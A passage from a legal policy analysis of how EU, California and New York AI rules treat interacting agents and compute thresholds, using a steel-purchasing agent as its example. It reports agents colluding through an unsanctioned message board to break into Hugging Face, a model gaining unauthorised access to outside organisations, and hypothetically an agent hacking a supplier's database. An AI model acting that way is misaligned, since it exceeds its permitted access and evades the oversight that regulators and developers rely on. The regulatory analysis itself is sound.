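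In recital (i) of the Code, signatories recognise that "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation is particularly important" if the chapter is to stay effective as AI develops. Purposive interpretation means reading a provision's words in light of its purpose. The purpose of matching the expected use context is to find out how the model will behave in practice, and scaffolding and tools are only examples of context. If a developer expects its model to spend most of its time bargaining with other agents, a test in which the other side follows a fixed script doesn't match that context very well.

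A more technical argument rests on the glossary, where "including" and its grammatical variants introduce "the minimum required by the term referred to". In Appendix 1.3.2, propensities "include" collusion and mis-coordination. Measure 7.1 requires every Model Report to describe the model's propensities and affordances, this time without an "and/or". Together, these provisions seem to require at least a brief statement about how the model tends to behave towards other models. However, Appendix 1.3 offers its list "for the purpose of systemic risk identification", so a provider could reply that the list doesn't define "propensities" elsewhere.

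The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) gives some idea of how officials might approach such disputes. It interprets Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and purpose, proportionality, and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect. The report doesn't cover interaction between models, but the same method would favour a reading in which the entries on collusion and conflict make some difference to what providers do.

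Reading the text in light of its purpose has limits, though. Recital (i) ties interpretation to the assessment of *systemic* risks, which the Act defines narrowly. Appendix 3.2 also refers to a context "informed by integrations into AI systems", and a supplier's agent is not part of the system into which the software firm has integrated the model.

How far a provider must examine interaction between agents probably depends on the risk. Signatories must analyse loss of control and cyber offence, two of the four compulsory risks, for every model, and must use state-of-the-art methods to trace how such harms could come about. If agents could realistically help one another to evade oversight or break into a network, a provider that ignored this possibility would probably fail to meet that duty. For a risk outside the compulsory four, the provider must consider interaction when it compiles its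 list of risks, but it need not run any tests if it then reasonably concludes that the risk is not systemic.

Agents have already helped one another in this way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the evaluator METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. All the agents belonged to one developer, which could in principle have tested them together. After that incident, a signatory would struggle to argue that interaction between agents is irrelevant to cyber offence or loss of control.

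### What "overall systemic risk" adds up

Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to decide whether each identified systemic risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. The glossary does not define "overall systemic risk". Out of context, it might mean the total risk that AI poses to the EU, which would require each provider to consider other providers' models too.

The surrounding text suggests a narrower reading. The measure concerns whether the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and signatories must define their risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. The overall risk is therefore the sum of one model's risks across its versions. Considering that sum still has some value, because risks that are tolerable separately may be too much in combination.

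A calculation shows what the sum leaves out. Suppose a model poses n independent risks, and that risk i has a probability pᵢ of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With four risks of 0.5% each, P is about 2%. Suppose the provider has justified a limit of 3% for the overall risk, so that the model passes. If ten providers each release a model with the same risks, and the models cause disasters independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 18%. Every provider could have followed Measure 4.1 correctly, yet none of them would have had to calculate or justify the larger figure. (The numbers are invented, and the Code also allows estimates in words, such as "moderate".)

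The 18% also excludes harm from interactions between the models. Ten models form 45 pairs, plus larger groups, and each provider knows only its own model well.

The Code looks across models within one company. A provider's Framework covers all its models in the class, and the provider may write a single Model Report for several models if their assessments make sense only together. Under Measure 7.5, the Model Report must also describe material changes that the model brings to the "systemic risk landscape", such as a new training technique that others might copy. The AI Office receives every signatory's reports, so it is better placed than any provider to add up risks across companies. But the Code's commitments bind the signatories, and none requires the AI Office to do this.

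### The purchasing agent under the Code

Suppose the model behind the purchasing agent is in the systemic-risk class and its developer has signed the Code. Before release, the developer lists the possible risks. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include economic security, and the Code also lists agents that bargain with one another as a source of risk. The developer should therefore at least notice that buying and selling agents might together push up the price of steel.

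The developer then has to decide whether this risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. On the moderate reading of the Act, that depends on whether the most advanced models would push prices up much more than older ones would. They might, if better planning makes it easier to sustain a high price without explicit agreement, but a simple model that copies its competitors' prices might raise prices just as much. The developer could test this in a simulated market, but the Code requires tests only once the developer has identified the risk as systemic. At this stage it could rely on published research and past incidents, and if it found little research, it might rule the risk out.

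If the risk stays on the list, the Code requires the developer to write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and set criteria for what is acceptable. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include simulations. The developer could have copies of its model play the buyers and the suppliers, bring in rival models through their public interfaces, and compare the resulting prices with those that older models reach. It could learn something useful without the suppliers' private software, although it could not reproduce their instructions exactly. If the risk were unacceptable, the developer would have to reduce it before proceeding, perhaps by training the model differently or restricting its use in price negotiations.

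If the developer drops the risk from its list, it must still test for the four compulsory risks in a realistic setting. For cyber offence, that means giving the model the kinds of tools a purchasing agent has. Testers might discover that the model tries to break into the supplier's database when it cannot get a quote. They might also learn something about how it bargains, since evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but they would not have to check for higher prices.

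Once the agent is in use, the developer's monitoring duties depend largely on who runs it. A developer that sold its own purchasing agent would have to monitor the model inside that product. In this example the software firm runs the agent, so the developer has more freedom in how it gathers information. It can see only the negotiations in which its own model takes part, and it cannot see the rival model's reasoning. If the buyers and suppliers all used agents built on the same model, its developer could examine both sides, as far as its privacy terms allowed, and the Code's general duty to monitor the model's effects would have more force.

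### How the drafts treated risks between models

No version of the list of compulsory risks has separately listed harm from interacting models. The first draft, published in November 2024, named six risks: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the list had shrunk to the four in the final Code. A risk from interacting models had to come under one of these headings, most naturally loss of control, or count as an additional risk.

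The treatment of additional risks changed more, because the final text dropped the voluntary approach that the AI Act's negotiators had objected to. An economic harm that fits none of the four headings, such as higher steel prices, must now be given at least some consideration.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

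A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance through other means. If the purchasing agent negotiates with a sales agent built on a non-signatory's model, Article 55 applies to both developers, provided both models are in the class it covers, but only the signatory has promised to match the expected scaffolding and tools in its evaluations.

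Under the Code's stated objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The chapter's chairs likewise describe the Code as one way to comply with some of the Act's duties, in a statement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. A signatory could follow the Code fully and still face the argument that Article 55 required it to examine interaction more closely.

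### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026, but they do not yet cover every model. Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office first used the powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent providers formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the safety questions covered protection against security threats, access for independent testers, and monitoring after release. Monitoring comes closest to integration, because to answer those questions a provider has to show what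 it knows about how its model is used. Mätzler also notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers. The software firm could use it to report a problem that the model's developer had missed.

After the summer's accidents, the Commission began a more specific inquiry. According to Euronews, it is investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic over a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, recounts from the same reporting that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

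The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption protects the companies in these cases. Whether it does also affects how far the Code reaches. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out to her that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market", and he thinks it is unclear how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that is still in testing.

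If the lawyers are right, the Act would be hard to apply to some of the clearest evidence about how agents behave together, because that evidence comes from tests before release. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission might argue that a test no longer counts as laboratory testing once an agent enters another company's network. It might also cite the Code, whose signatories recognise that they should manage risk during development as well as after release.

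The Commission has stressed that it can act on what it finds. In September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents. By late November the Commission was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

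As reported, none of these questions concerns how models from different providers affect one another. The Commission's guidance on the chapter has so far focused more on the people who do the work. Besides the report on responsibility inside companies, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside testers should have.

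Two bodies could take up the question of interaction. One is a taskforce that signatories have formed to apply the Code consistently. It is chaired by the AI Office and could agree on how to test agents from several companies together. The other is the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. Uuk reports that when the forum met on 16 November 2026, its members considered advising on either AI agents or AI companions.

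## Do the EU's rules for AI systems fill the gap?

The software firm behind the purchasing agent has no duties under the Code of Practice, but it is covered by the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems. Lawmakers wrote these rules first and added those for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. How the Act treats a system depends mainly on the use its provider intends. The Act bans a few uses and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and light ones on the rest.

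These rules apply to the finished product, including its payment tool and supplier database, and some expressly mention interaction with other AI systems. But those provisions apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent that buys steel is almost certainly not high-risk.

### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU product law already requires an outside assessment, as it does for many medical devices. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

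Only the listed uses within each area count. A system stays on the list even if a manager approves every decision, but its provider can claim an exemption if the system only does narrow or preparatory tasks.

Buying materials is not a use listed in Annex III, but a purchasing agent might do something that is. For example, it might check whether a supplier is likely to go bankrupt before placing an order. Annex III covers systems that judge the creditworthiness of natural persons. The European Commission explains that, under the draft, a system that scores only companies is not high-risk. A self-employed haulier is a natural person, but a score that uses only business data doesn't make the system high-risk either. The agent would become high-risk if the software firm intended it to examine the haulier's personal finances, even as one purpose among many.

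An agent that orders chlorine for a waterworks is a harder case, because Annex III includes safety components used in supplying water. Since July 2026 the Act has excluded systems used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency or automation, but a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health. The agent might meet that test, because its failure could let the chlorine run out. A provider that had sold the agent for general purchasing could argue that it never intended it as a safety component.

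*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents into nine categories by what they do. An agent that reads invoices, checks them against orders and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also judges creditworthiness, whereas ranking job applicants is enough to make an agent high-risk. Both agents might run on the same model with similar tools.

If the purchasing agent isn't high-risk, its provider must still comply with the Act's bans and tell people when they are dealing with AI, though the duty to tell people has no effect when the other party is a supplier's agent. Beyond that, the Act "merely encourages" providers to follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026).

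### What the provider of a high-risk system must assess

Suppose the software firm adapts its agent to recruit warehouse workers, which is a listed use. Article 9 would require the firm to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and to test the system. Other articles set requirements for data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the agent, the firm would have to show that the agent met all these requirements, usually through its own assessment.

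Three provisions bring in other companies' AI:

- Article 9 covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this to include misuse resulting from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems".
- Article 15(4) requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems.
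- Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after release and, where relevant, to analyse its interaction with other AI systems.

The firm would therefore have to consider what happens when job seekers use their own agents, which might hide instructions to the recruiter's agent inside a CV. This duty is firmer than anything in the Code on interaction between agents. But each provider considers only risks involving its own system, and Article 9 is limited to health, safety and fundamental rights. A rise in the price of steel is an economic harm, so the firm probably wouldn't have to assess it even if credit checks had made the purchasing agent high-risk.

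In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that the requirements suit agents at all. A test of accuracy needs a right answer, and many tasks given to agents have none. The paper describes experiments from 2025 in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices but then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A provider that had tested it only at Anthropic could have been badly misled about how it would behave at the newspaper.

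### Is a general agent high-risk?

Many agents have no single purpose. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as set out in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission infers that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, which makes the system high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude uses that the advertising promotes.

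The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out a different reading, in which the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines its intended purpose by deciding what to do with it. On this reading, the user may take on a provider's duties if that use is high-risk.

The Act's definition supports the Commission's reading, because it refers to the provider's intention and not the user's. But Article 25 mentions general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until somebody changes their purpose, so the legislators evidently did not expect every general-purpose system to start as high-risk. The Commission's reading allows for such systems if their providers have clearly ruled out the listed uses.

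Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether authorities may look beyond a provider's stated intention to how people actually use an agent, and they welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity". But the draft is not binding, and the European Commission was inviting comments on it until 23 July 2026.

If the Commission's reading prevails, whether a system counts as high-risk will depend largely on how the company describes it. If the software firm sold its agent as an assistant for any office task, the agent would be high-risk because customers could use it to screen job applicants. The same agent would not be high-risk if the firm sold it solely for buying materials and said so everywhere, even though it would bargain with suppliers in the same way.

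This disagreement is not about whether agents are AI systems. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, although the word "agent" has no legal definition. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. The amendments of July 2026 mention "Agentic AI" only under emerging technologies, in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

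### How the rules for models and systems connect

Several provisions link the duties for a model with those for a system built on it.

Under Recital 97, a developer that puts its own model into its own product has duties for both the model and the system, even if it never offers the model separately. A developer that sold only a purchasing agent, for example, would still have to assess the model inside it if that model had systemic risk.

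If another company builds the product, as the software firm does, Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer to give that company documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations and, where applicable, on how the model can interact with outside software. The European Commission says firms need this information to build their products and meet their own duties. But Article 53 does not require the software firm to tell the developer what it has built, which is one reason the Code's duties on integration depend so much on what the developer happens to know.

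Article 25 determines when someone other than the original provider becomes a system's provider. A manufacturer that bought the purchasing agent and repurposed it to rank job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system. The software firm would then have to supply documentation, disclose known failures and give the manufacturer access for testing. It would not have to do any of this if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. Such an exclusion can also keep a provider out of the high-risk class.

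Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with the companies that supply its models, tools and other components. These agreements must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. A steel supplier's sales agent is not a component of the purchasing agent, so Article 25(4) would not require an agreement with the sales agent's maker.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

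*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The provisions on interaction with other AI systems therefore have no practical effect yet.

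Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties as long as its design did not change significantly, unless its provider intended it for public authorities, in which case it would have to comply by August 2030.

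The Omnibus also moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. Article 75 already gave the office powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Now the office alone supervises these systems, including when the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. It also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms and search engines. These changes took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy changes.

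Even when one company makes both the model and the system, national authorities supervise AI systems in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and products under EU safety law. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises in the EU, order access to the systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

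If the model's developer sold its own purchasing agent, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent. It could see both sides of a negotiation if the same developer also made the sales agent. In the running example, though, a national authority supervises the software firm's agent and the AI Office supervises the model. A supplier's agent might come under another country's authority. The Omnibus requires these authorities to cooperate, but it does not require any of them to examine how agents from different providers affect one another.

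### Who must assess agents from different providers?

The European Commission's draft guidelines come closest to treating several companies' agents as one unit. The Commission would classify linked AI systems as a single system when they jointly influence a decision about an individual, which prevents a provider from splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. The same applies to agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", as long as they serve a high-risk purpose together.

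Law firms describe this passage in broad terms. Gowling WLG advises that companies must assess multi-agent environments "end-to-end", with responsibility spread across the whole system. Freshfields also reads the draft as requiring an assessment of the whole system, but notes a limited exception for parts that are genuinely separable and do only procedural or preparatory work.

Gowling's summary goes further than the draft supports. The passage is about which systems are high-risk, and it applies only where the linked agents share a high-risk purpose. It wouldn't cover a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, which pursue opposite ends and have no purpose on the high-risk list. Even where it applies, it leaves open who the provider is when the agents come from different companies. For example, an employer might link one firm's agent for finding candidates to another firm's agent for ranking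 them. The employer could be the provider if it put the combination into service under its own name, but the draft doesn't say so.

| Situation | High-risk? | Who must examine the interaction under the system rules? |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent bargains with suppliers' agents over steel | No | Nobody |
| A general office agent, sold without excluding high-risk uses, does the same | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Its provider, but only for risks to its own system's reliability and to health, safety and fundamental rights |
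| A recruitment agent deals with job seekers' agents | Yes | The recruitment agent's provider, for its own system |
| An employer links two firms' agents to choose staff | Yes, as one system | The provider of the combination, whom the draft does not identify |

The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle who is responsible for linked agents. It would find it much harder to classify the steel negotiations as high-risk. Under Article 7, it can add uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas, and only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. Ordinary commercial purchasing fits none of those areas, so the EU's legislators would probably have to amend the Act.

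## Do California and New York regulate a model or a developer?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate both models and developers. They use a model's training compute to decide which developers are covered, and revenue to decide how much each developer must do. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives SB 53's official title as "Artificial intelligence models: large developers", which names both. Neither law has a counterpart to the EU's separate rules for AI systems, so their requirements depend on how they define a model and its developer.

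### Five nested definitions

SB 53 builds up to the companies it covers in five steps:

1. An **artificial intelligence model** is "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs.
2. A **foundation model** is an artificial intelligence model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
3. A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
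4. A **frontier developer** is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
5. A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

New York's amended act repeats all five almost word for word.

The first definition calls a model a "system", so read literally it could cover the whole purchasing agent. Other provisions in AGORA's copy of SB 53 suggest a narrower meaning. A developer can deploy a frontier model by letting a third party combine it with "other software", which implies that the other software is not part of the model. The definition of catastrophic risk also distinguishes the model from other software.

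Even on the literal reading, the software firm behind the purchasing agent would not be a frontier developer, because it has not used 10^26 operations to train anything. But if a frontier developer sold its own purchasing agent, adding a new payment tool might count as a change to the "model" on that reading, and the developer might have to publish a new transparency report.

Under the fourth definition, a developer that intends to use enough compute becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights when its training is 60% complete, and someone later dies as a result. The developer might argue that the stolen weights were not yet a frontier model, so it has no incident to report. The state could reply that the definition of a frontier developer includes a person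 who "initiated the training of, a frontier model", so "frontier model" must include models still in training.

### Adding up to 10^26

The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer later applies. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model on text and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning:

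8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning reaches the compute threshold alone, but together they exceed it by 10%. The model crosses the threshold two-thirds of the way through reinforcement learning. If the developer planned both stages from the start, it was already a frontier developer when pretraining began.

The result can change if the developer divides the same work differently. It might make two versions from the pretrained model, one for negotiation and one for chemistry, and spend 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning on each. The developer has still used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but each version took only 9.5 × 10^25, including pretraining. Neither statute requires developers to add up the operations for separate versions, so probably neither version is a frontier model.

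Two companies could also split the training, with one releasing the pretrained model's weights for anyone to download and the other adding the 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. Training the finished model would have taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but a frontier developer must itself have used enough computing power, and neither company would have. There might then be a frontier model without a frontier developer, in which case nobody would have any duties. A regulator could respond that the count includes the "original training run" no matter who carried it out, and the text supports either reading.

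Corporate groups raise a similar problem, because affiliates' revenue is combined under the statutes, but there is no explicit provision for combining their compute. One subsidiary might pretrain a model and another finish it, although a parent company that directed both could be said to have "initiated the training". New York's definition of "person" partly resolves this by including a "group of persons acting in concert", while SB 53 doesn't define the word.

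The statutes also omit much of the detail in the European Commission's guidelines. For example, they do not specify whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, so a developer near the threshold has some freedom in how it counts.

### Which duties follow the model and which follow the company

Once a company is a frontier developer, some of its duties concern individual models and others concern the company as a whole.

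| Duty | Who bears it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and review it yearly | Large frontier developers | All the company's frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | Each new or "substantially modified" frontier model |
| Summarise risk assessments in that report | Large frontier developers | The same model |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Frontier models used inside the company |
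| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Events involving one or more of the company's frontier models |
| Protect whistleblowers (California only) | All frontier developers | Risks from any foundation model, and violations of SB 53 |
| File a disclosure statement (New York only) | Large frontier developers | The company |

A smaller developer's transparency report only has to give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of this requires the developer to assess what the model might do.

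Revenue also determines who can be fined. Both acts allow their main civil penalties only against large frontier developers. A smaller developer that never published a transparency report would break the law, but neither act sets a penalty for that. In California, employees who work on safety could still sue it for retaliating against them.

Under the revenue test, developers of identical models can have different duties. Suppose a start-up has raised $5 billion from investors, trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and earned $40 million last year. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not need a framework. If a subsidiary of a supermarket chain trained the same model, the chain's revenue would make the subsidiary a large frontier developer. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer or is under common control with it. Because the test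 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a start-up that first earned $600 million in 2026 would become a large frontier developer in January 2027.

A company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is, though it is a reasonable guide to whether the company can afford to comply. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future "pose significant catastrophic risk" and that the state may then need more legislation.

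### SB 1047 and the report that followed

California's first attempt at a frontier law, the 2024 bill SB 1047, covered more of what other companies do with a model. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut the models down promptly. Both chambers passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

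The bill applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, and to their "derivatives", which included copies of a covered model combined with other software. The purchasing agent would plausibly have counted as a derivative. The model's developer would then have had to take reasonable care that the agent did not cause or enable a catastrophe, even though another company had built it. An earlier draft, which the legislative database LegiPlex summarises, was narrower on incident reports, covering derivatives only if they were in the developer's "custody, control, or possession".

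Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. SB 53 has no such rule and does not mention derivative models.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were deployed in high-risk settings. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, he then commissioned an expert report, and SB 53 draws heavily on it but omits many of SB 1047's stricter duties. SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, still used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

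*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compared several ways to decide whom a law should cover: the size of the developer, the resources used to make the model (including compute), the model's measured capabilities, and its effects once people use it. It was sceptical of general measures of company size. It considered compute the most attractive of the resource measures, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes. It also advised lawmakers to be ready to change which measure the law uses, as well as the threshold.

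SB 53 follows this advice only in part. It combines compute with a second test, but that test is revenue, a general measure of company size. The objection to such measures is weaker here because revenue matters only for companies that have already met the compute test. Neither state's law uses a model's capabilities or number of users to decide whether the model is covered.

### New York's two versions

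New York's original RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, was closer to SB 1047. The March 2026 amendment replaced its text with one based on California's SB 53.

| | December 2025 act | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | Included if made from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million | No separate rule |
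| Company with the main duties | Has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models | Frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue, including affiliates |
| Company disclosure statement | None | Renewed at least every two years |

Under the December act, any company that had trained a frontier model, other than a distilled one, had by definition spent over $100 million on compute, so it also passed the test for the company. The amendment made the company test independent of the model test. The start-up with $40 million in revenue would probably have had the full duties under the old text, but now has only the lighter ones.

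With the cost condition dropped, cheaper computing also no longer takes models outside the law. At the chip speed the Commission uses in its guidelines, training with 1.1 × 10^26 operations takes about 62 million chip-hours. At illustrative prices, this would cost $124 million at $2 an hour or $93 million at $1.50 an hour. The December act would have counted the model as a frontier model only at the higher price, while the amended act does so at either price.

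The loss of the distillation clause has the opposite effect. Under the clause, a student model that learned from a frontier parent would also have been a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million to train. At $2 an hour, $5 million pays for about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the general threshold. Now the student's training must pass the general threshold of 10^26. The parent's compute probably does not count, because the student is trained separately and is not a modification of its parent. A developer that instead cut parts out of the parent and retrained the rest might have to count the compute for both the parent's original training and the retraining.

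But the old clause would not have covered everyone who distilled a frontier model. A rival that spent $6 million distilling one would have made a frontier model, but it would not have counted as a large developer because it had spent less than $100 million. The clause mainly affected companies that also trained very large models of their own.

The December act also prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text drops this prohibition. However, under the bill published by the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the new oversight office's costs.

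The statement must give the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and a publicly traded one only those who own at least half. The company must file again after two years, or sooner if the facts change materially or ownership of the frontier model passes to someone else. The act does not require the company to list its models, although the office can ask for more information. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so New York will have a public register of companies but not necessarily of models.

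### Leading models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A day later, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted the statement that many of the models had used "considerably less" and added that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic had confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning. The figures therefore seem to cover roughly what the statutes count.

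Kaplan's statement is compatible with some Claude models being above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the larger Mythos and Fable models had exceeded it but that several Opus models had not. If he is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer. It would remain one even if all its later models were below the threshold, because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model.

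Suppose such a company releases another model, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. For this model, it does not have to:

- publish a transparency report
- assess catastrophic risks under its framework
- send the state summaries of the risks from using the model internally
- report critical safety incidents, although California encourages it to do so.

The company must still maintain its framework for its frontier models and, in New York, keep its disclosure statement up to date. California's whistleblower rules still apply, because they cover danger from any foundation model. A safety employee who reasonably believed that the smaller model posed a catastrophic risk could tell the Attorney General and have legal protection against retaliation. The company itself would not have to tell the state about that risk. New York's amended act has no whistleblower rules.

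The company might cover the smaller model in its framework anyway. Both statutes penalise a large frontier developer that does not follow its own framework, so this voluntary promise might be enforceable. The company could object that a framework is legally a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and that both acts define catastrophic risk as coming from frontier models.

A company that trained all its models with fewer than 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer, so neither law would apply to it, even if it had the most capable model in the world and billions of dollars in revenue. But in the EU, training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations is nine times the threshold for presumed systemic risk, so the provider would have to carry out the full assessment.

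Dropping the distillation clause may have widened this gap. Nesov speculates that one Opus model was partly distilled from a larger Anthropic model. If so, the December version of the RAISE Act might have covered the Opus model regardless of its own operation count, provided that the larger model was a frontier model and the distillation cost enough.

Kaplan's figures are hard to check from outside Anthropic. Nesov had estimated that the first Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and he revised his estimate after the announcement. One difficulty is that recent chips perform at least twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an observer who knew exactly how many chips a company used, and for how long, could still be wrong by a factor of two or more.

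Public estimates of compute also vary widely. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at about 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That is more than ten times what most of the Claude models used. Sacks and Kaplan could both be right if Sacks meant only the very largest models. The statutes will not resolve such disagreements, because they don't require developers to disclose training compute. Each company decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and it doesn't need to tell anyone if it concludes that it hasn't.

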